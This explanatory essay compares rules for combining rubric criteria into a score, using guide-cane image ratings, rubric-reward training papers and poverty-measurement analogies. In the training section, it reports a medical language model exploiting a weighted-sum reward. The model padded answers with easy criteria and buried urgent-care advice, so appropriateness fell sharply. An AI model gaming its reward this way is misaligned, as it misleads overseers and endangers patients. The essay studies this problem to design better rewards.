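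Researchers often don't justify their choice of scoring method. Of the 145 health care studies that Kara and colleagues reviewed, 48 used all-or-none scoring and eight used a lower threshold such as 70%. Researchers gave a reason for their method in only 36 of the 145.

Whether a company should act on the label depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the workshops, the majority accepted 13 of the 15 pictures that passed the rubrics and 11 of the 69 that failed. If showing an unacceptable picture is $R$ times as bad as discarding an acceptable one, publishing the passes makes sense when $R$ is below 13/2, or 6.5, and discarding the fails makes sense when $R$ is above 11/58, or about 0.2. Between those values, following the label is better than publishing everything or nothing. The rubrics were shaped by these same pictures, so the range may be narrower for new ones.

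The calculation also treats all failing pictures alike, though some are probably much safer to publish than others. If cane users could accept a curved handle but not a missing tip, a lower cut-off wouldn't help, because pictures with either fault would pass.

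## What other ways of combining criteria are there, and what do they cost?

A rule that accepts a curved handle but rejects a missing tip treats the two criteria differently, so someone has to decide which matters more. Every alternative to the all-or-nothing rule requires a decision like this. The alternatives differ in what someone must decide and in what happens when the decision is wrong.

### Five other rules

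As before, let $x_i = 1$ if an item meets criterion $i$ and $x_i = 0$ if it doesn't, with $n$ criteria in all. Let the weights $w_i$ be positive numbers that add up to 1. The weighted sum is

$$W = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_nx_n$$

With equal weights, a weighted average is the fraction of criteria met. The rule assumes that the value of meeting a criterion doesn't depend on what else the item gets right, so meeting enough minor criteria can make up for missing any major one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a weighted sum that, before rescaling, gave a weight of 1.0 to criteria labelled "Essential", 0.7 to "Important" ones and 0.3 to "Optional" ones. Essential criteria therefore count for more but aren't required, since meeting four optional ones adds 1.2, which is more than the 1.0 lost by missing an essential one.

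Another option is to pass any item that meets at least $k$ of the $n$ criteria:

$$K = 1 \text{ if } x_1 + \cdots + x_n \geq k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A $k$-of-$n$ rule passes a response that meets at least $k$ of the $n$ criteria. Setting $k = n$ gives the all-or-nothing rule. Any lower cut-off treats the criteria as interchangeable, because a response can miss any $n-k$ of them and still pass.

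The geometric mean is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. It reproduces the all-or-nothing label when the scores are yes-or-no answers, so it needs graded scores between 0 and 1, such as the probabilities that Kamath and colleagues took from a model judge. Using it means accepting that halving the score on any criterion lowers the total by the same proportion.

A gate separates the criteria into essential ones, which must all hold, and others, which only add credit. If $E$ is the list of essential criteria, then

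$$T = \Big(\prod_{i \in E} x_i\Big) \times W$$

A gate on essential criteria gives the weighted sum when no criteria are listed as essential, and the all-or-nothing label when all of them are. It depends on people being able to tell the essential criteria from the rest.

The last rule sorts the criteria into groups $I_1, \ldots, I_m$, applies the all-or-nothing rule within each group and adds up the results:

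$$Q = W_1 \prod_{i \in I_1} x_i + \cdots + W_m \prod_{i \in I_m} x_i$$

Here $W_g$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $g$. This rule assumes that the criteria in a group have value only when all of them are met, and that each complete group has value by itself. Johnson and colleagues already arranged the guide cane rubric's criteria into two groups by theme. Five are about whether a blind person could use the cane, and two are about confusion with other objects, such as walking sticks.

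### Three canes under every rule

Of three invented pictures, the first shows an otherwise correct white cane with candy-cane stripes, and the second shows one with a curved handle. The third shows a short, bent grey stick with a straight handle and no tip, which misses four criteria: deformity, length, white sections and tip.

Suppose the handle is essential and the stripes are minor. The published rubric doesn't rank its criteria, but Johnson and colleagues describe the straight handle as critically important to the community. Treating the stripes as minor is only an assumption for this example.

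| Rule | Striped cane | Curved handle | Grey stick | What someone has to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | The list of criteria |
| Fraction met | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.43 | Equal weights |
| Weighted sum, handle worth half | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.67 | The weights |
| Pass at 6 of 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The cut-off |
| Geometric mean, 0.1 for a miss | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.27 | The value given to a miss |
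| Gate, handle essential, equal weights | 0.86 | 0 | 0.43 | The list of essentials and the weights |
| All-or-nothing within themes | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 | The grouping and the weights |

The fraction met, the cut-off at six, and the geometric mean with a fixed value for a miss depend only on the number of misses. All three put the curved-handle cane above the grey stick, and they penalise a curved handle and stripes equally. The gate and the heavily weighted sum penalise those two misses differently, but they put the grey stick above the curved-handle cane. Few cane users would agree with that order, since the grey stick is barely recognisable as a guide cane.

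The gate goes wrong here because only one criterion is listed as essential. Adding white sections to the list would lower the grey stick's score to 0, but each added criterion also moves the gate closer to the all-or-nothing rule.

The grouped rule gives the curved handle and the grey stick the same score because four misses in one group lower the score no more than one does. It scores the striped cane higher only because the stripes criterion belongs to the smaller group. A cane whose only fault was a missing tip would also score 0.29, even if cane users thought the tip less important than the stripes.

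*PRISM* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines two rules, a gate and then a cut-off, to decide whether an image satisfies a rubric. An image that fails any "Critical" criterion fails outright. Otherwise, "Important" criteria count three times as much as "Optional" ones, and the image passes if it earns at least half the available weight. If the handle is critical, the stripes optional and the other five cane criteria important, the striped cane passes with 15/16 of the weight. The cane with the curved handle fails at the gate, and the grey stick fails at the cut-off with 4/16. These are probably the most sensible results of any rule here, but someone has to justify the cut-off, the three-to-one ratio and the sorting of criteria into three levels.

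In a check of 967 judgements from that project, two people agreed on 91.3% of all rules and on 99.3% of the critical ones, which implies about 85% agreement on the rest. A veto is safer when scorers agree on it this often. But a model wrote the rules and set their priorities, so the agreement doesn't show that the critical rules are the ones people care about. Agreement would also be high if nearly every image met the critical rules.

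### Changing the rule when comparing answers

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested how much the aggregation rule matters. They took 1,500 cases from two benchmarks with expert-written criteria, and a model judge assessed each criterion once. They then combined the same judgements in four ways: a plain weighted average and an average that worked upwards through a tree of related criteria, each with and without an extra reweighting step. For each method, they measured how often the better of two responses got the higher score.

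| Rule | Judge: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Judge: Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Tree average | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Weighted average, reweighted | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Tree average, reweighted | 72.5% | 71.3% |

The only improvement over the plain weighted average came with Llama as the judge, and it amounts to four cases out of 1,500.

Weights often make little difference in a comparison because they can change the winner only when each response meets a criterion that the other misses, as in the earlier example of the two answers about getting to campus. If one response meets every criterion that the other meets and at least one more, it wins under any positive weights.

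All four rules that Qian and colleagues tested were weighted averages, so their experiment doesn't show that all rules are equivalent. They didn't test a gate, a cut-off or an all-or-nothing label. An all-or-nothing label would have tied any two responses that both missed something, so it couldn't have ranked them.

Grouping made more difference to how well the judge assessed the criteria. In another experiment, the researchers edited correct responses to break particular criteria and asked the judge to identify exactly which ones. When the broken criteria came from several groups, DeepSeek got the whole list right for 23.9% of responses if it assessed each criterion separately. This rose to 28.2% when it also saw the headings above each criterion, but fell to 16.4% when it first had to pick out the groups that contained a fault, because missing a group meant missing every broken criterion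 in it.

Johnson and colleagues gave GPT-4o the cane criteria under their theme headings, which is closer to the version that helped. Having the judge give only one verdict per group may be riskier.

### Equal weights can have unequal effects

Even when every criterion has the same weight, a judge may in effect give some of them more influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as

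$$\Delta_i = (\text{average score when the criterion is met}) - (\text{average score when it is not})$$

In an equally weighted average of $n$ criteria, meeting criterion $i$ raises the expected total by $\Delta_i/n$, where $\Delta_i$ is the increase in the expected score on that criterion. If the judge could always tell whether a criterion was met, every $\Delta_i$ would be 1 and every criterion would count equally.

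The gains are uneven in GPT-4o's answers on the 50 guide canes. GPT-4o marked the handle requirement as met for 97% of straight handles and 28% of curved ones, a gain of 0.69. It marked 100% of the sound canes and 89% of the deformed ones as free of deformity, a gain of 0.11. A straight handle therefore raises the fraction of criteria GPT-4o marks as met about six times as much as a sound shape does, although both criteria have a weight of one seventh.

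Fan and colleagues tried the obvious correction, rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain, and it made the rankings worse. They did this using the true answers, which a real user wouldn't have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response sets ranked entirely correctly, meaning that responses meeting more criteria ranked higher, fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. When they converted the judge's scores to yes-or-no answers before rescaling, the share fell slightly on one dataset and rose slightly on the other.

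Rescaling can backfire because it magnifies the judge's mistakes along with its correct answers. For the deformity criterion, rescaling would multiply GPT-4o's answers by about nine. The imbalance can also help if the criteria with large gains happen to favour the better response. On the first dataset, Mistral-7B ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

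Fan and colleagues instead limit how far any single criterion can separate two responses. This method gave the best rankings of those they compared. They judged correctness by the number of criteria met, so the method makes scores follow the rubric more closely but may not bring them closer to people's preferences.

### Changing the rule when training a model

The choice of rule can matter much more if a model trains on the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. A model judge gave each version of the model two scores. Coverage measures how well its answers meet detailed criteria specific to each question, the kind used in training. Appropriateness measures how well they meet separate, physician-written criteria about whether the answer gets the main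 decision right.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, all-or-nothing within groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
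| ProRubric with partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long answer.

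The paper attributes the problem to the fixed weight each criterion has in a weighted sum. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as the right decision about emergency care, and it is far easier to produce. The researchers checked this before any training by editing the starting model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

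In ProRubric, the paper's alternative, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, and rewrites each group as one requirement. It also gives each group a failure clause, such as "delaying urgent care", which cancels the group's credit if it applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the groups' credit.

Within a group, the incentive works as it does under the all-or-nothing rule. If misses are independent, meeting a criterion raises the expected score by the group's weight multiplied by the chance of meeting all the other criteria in the group. For example, a rubric might have nine equally weighted criteria in three groups of three. Under a plain weighted sum, meeting any criterion adds 1/9, or 0.11. With groups, it adds an average of 0.27 if the model meets each of the other two criteria in the group 90% of the time, but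 only 0.013 if it meets each of them 20% of the time. The model therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion in a group whose other criteria it usually misses.

The experiments support part of this explanation. Changing the weights or shortening the answers barely changed appropriateness, while grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. But partial credit within groups worked about as well as the all-or-nothing rule, and so did one overall score for the whole list. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the all-or-nothing rule is the better way to combine criteria within a group. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns credit by itself.

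Every version trained with a rubric reward still scored well below the starting model on appropriateness. ProRubric also adds up the scores from its groups, so the model can still earn a higher reward by covering more topics, and its answers were about three times as long as the starting model's. Using a single group would remove that incentive, but in about two thirds of the batches with one group, every answer got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

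Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria seems to matter there as well as their grouping.

Gates address the same problem more directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one because a weighted sum could let success on additional criteria offset failure on essential ones. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1, and the whole reward drops to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met.

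Their models averaged between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher on 15 visual benchmarks than models rewarded only for a correct final answer. This shows that a gated reward can work, but the method also included new ways of checking answers and rescaling scores. The researchers didn't test the gate separately, so we don't know how much of the gain came from it.

A gate can also make rewards more common than an all-or-nothing rule does. If a model meets each of 19 criteria 80% of the time, independently, it meets all of them in 1.4% of its answers. If only three are essential, 51% of its answers pass the gate. Rewards would gradually become rarer again as the list of essential criteria grew.

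These results are consistent if we consider how the score is used. When researchers compare finished answers, the rule can only change their ranking, and similar weighted averages usually rank them similarly. When a model trains on the score, it can adapt its answers to the rule and exploit even a small mistake in the weights thousands of times. Changing the weights did little in either setting. Training results improved when criteria stopped earning credit separately, a change that Qian and colleagues didn't test. A benchmark built to compare answers becomes open to the same exploitation if developers start training on its rubric.

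### Counting the poor and measuring how poor they are

Economists have a similar problem when they measure poverty. A person can be short of income, schooling, health care or decent housing, and a government may want one figure for how many people are poor. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) treats who is poor and how deprived they are as separate questions.

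Their method uses two kinds of cut-off. One is set for each dimension, such as years of schooling, and anyone below it is deprived in that dimension. The other is a number $k$, and anyone deprived in at least $k$ of the $d$ dimensions is poor. If $q$ people out of $N$ are poor, then

$$H = \frac{q}{N}, \qquad A = \frac{\text{total deprivations among the poor}}{q \times d}, \qquad M_0 = H \times A$$

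$H$ is the share of people who are poor, $A$ is the average share of dimensions in which the poor are deprived, and $M_0$ is their product.

Suppose four people out of ten are poor, and they have 2, 2, 3 and 3 deprivations out of a possible 4. Then $H$ is 0.40, $A$ is 10/16, or about 0.63, and $M_0$ is 0.25. If one of the people with two deprivations also loses access to health care, that person is worse off, but $H$ stays at 0.40. $A$ rises to 11/16, or about 0.69, and $M_0$ rises to 0.275. Alkire and Foster treat this insensitivity as a defect of $H$, and the all-or-nothing pass rate shares it.

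With $k = 1$, a person with a single deprivation counts as poor, just as an image with a single miss fails. Alkire and Foster consider this reasonable if sufficiency in every dimension is essential. But they warn that with many dimensions, this rule often classifies most of the population as poor, including people whom many wouldn't consider poor. They cite a 1985 British study that counted people as poor only if they had at least three of 26 deprivations.

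For images, $H$ is the failure rate and $A$ is the average share of criteria that failing images miss. These are the figures for the 300 images that Johnson and colleagues scored by hand:

| Object | Failure rate ($H$) | Share of criteria missed by failing images ($A$) | $H \times A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 60% | 28% | 0.17 |
| Braille notetaker | 92% | 30% | 0.28 |
| Chundan Vallam | 100% | 32% | 0.32 |
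| Pallanguzhi | 82% | 41% | 0.33 |
| Kasavu saree | 88% | 46% | 0.41 |
| Mridangam | 90% | 81% | 0.73 |

Canes fail much less often than notetakers, but a failed cane is about as far from correct as a failed notetaker. Because $A$ is a share, it also accounts for rubric length. A failed saree misses fewer criteria on average than a failed notetaker (2.3 against 2.7), but the missed criteria are a much larger share of its five-criterion rubric.

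When one miss is enough to fail, $H \times A$ equals 1 minus the average fraction of criteria met, so the average fraction adds no information beyond the pass rate and $A$. Unlike the failure rate, the product can also be divided among the criteria. Of the 59 misses on guide canes, curved handles account for 36%, wrong length for 27%, stripes for 17%, deformity for 15% and missing tips for 5%.

$A$ can be misleading if it is reported without $H$. Suppose ten canes fail, five of them missing one criterion and five missing four. $A$ is 25/70, or 36%. If a new version of the generator fixes the five canes that missed one criterion, only those missing four still fail, and $A$ rises to 20/35, or 57%, even though the generator has improved.

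The method still requires judgement about weights. Alkire and Foster allow unequal weights but regard them as value judgements that should be open to public debate. One of their examples gives half the total weight to a single dimension and sets the second cut-off at half. Applied to the cane, with half the weight on the handle, this rule would fail any picture that had a curved handle or missed all six other criteria. Weights and a cut-off can therefore turn one criterion into a gate, perhaps without the person who chose them noticing.

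### What to publish beside the label

A study can keep its all-or-nothing label and still let readers work out the results under other rules. The most useful addition is a table of all the answers, with one row per image and one column per criterion. For the six cultural objects, the table would contain 2,400 ones and zeros, which the scorers had to record anyway.

Johnson and colleagues published the average for each criterion, which is a good start but can't replace the full set of judgements. For example, if the rule allowed one miss, the averages are consistent with anywhere from 21 to 41 of the 50 guide canes passing, a rate between 42% and 82%. The exact number depends on how many of the 30 failed canes had only one fault, which the scorers could have counted in minutes.

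It helps to report an all-or-nothing result under a second rule as well. Allowing one miss is a natural choice because it shows how many failures missed only one criterion. If the two pass rates are similar, most failures missed more than one. If they are far apart, the label depends heavily on whether every criterion is necessary. A study with a list of essential criteria could also report a gated result, but it should settle the list before scoring so that nobody can choose it to suit the results.

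A study can also report how often each criterion decides the label, by counting the images that missed only that criterion. These are the extra images that would pass if it were dropped. When the count is large, developers know what to fix, and everyone else knows which requirement to check most closely. A criterion that many images miss may still decide very few labels, as with the notetaker's keyboard.

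Reporting how people's own verdicts vary takes more work, since someone has to ask for them, but a small sample would limit that work. If four people from the community judged a random 20 of the 50 newer canes, they would give 80 quick answers. A table could then show how many of the four accepted each image, with the images grouped by whether they pass, narrowly fail or clearly fail.
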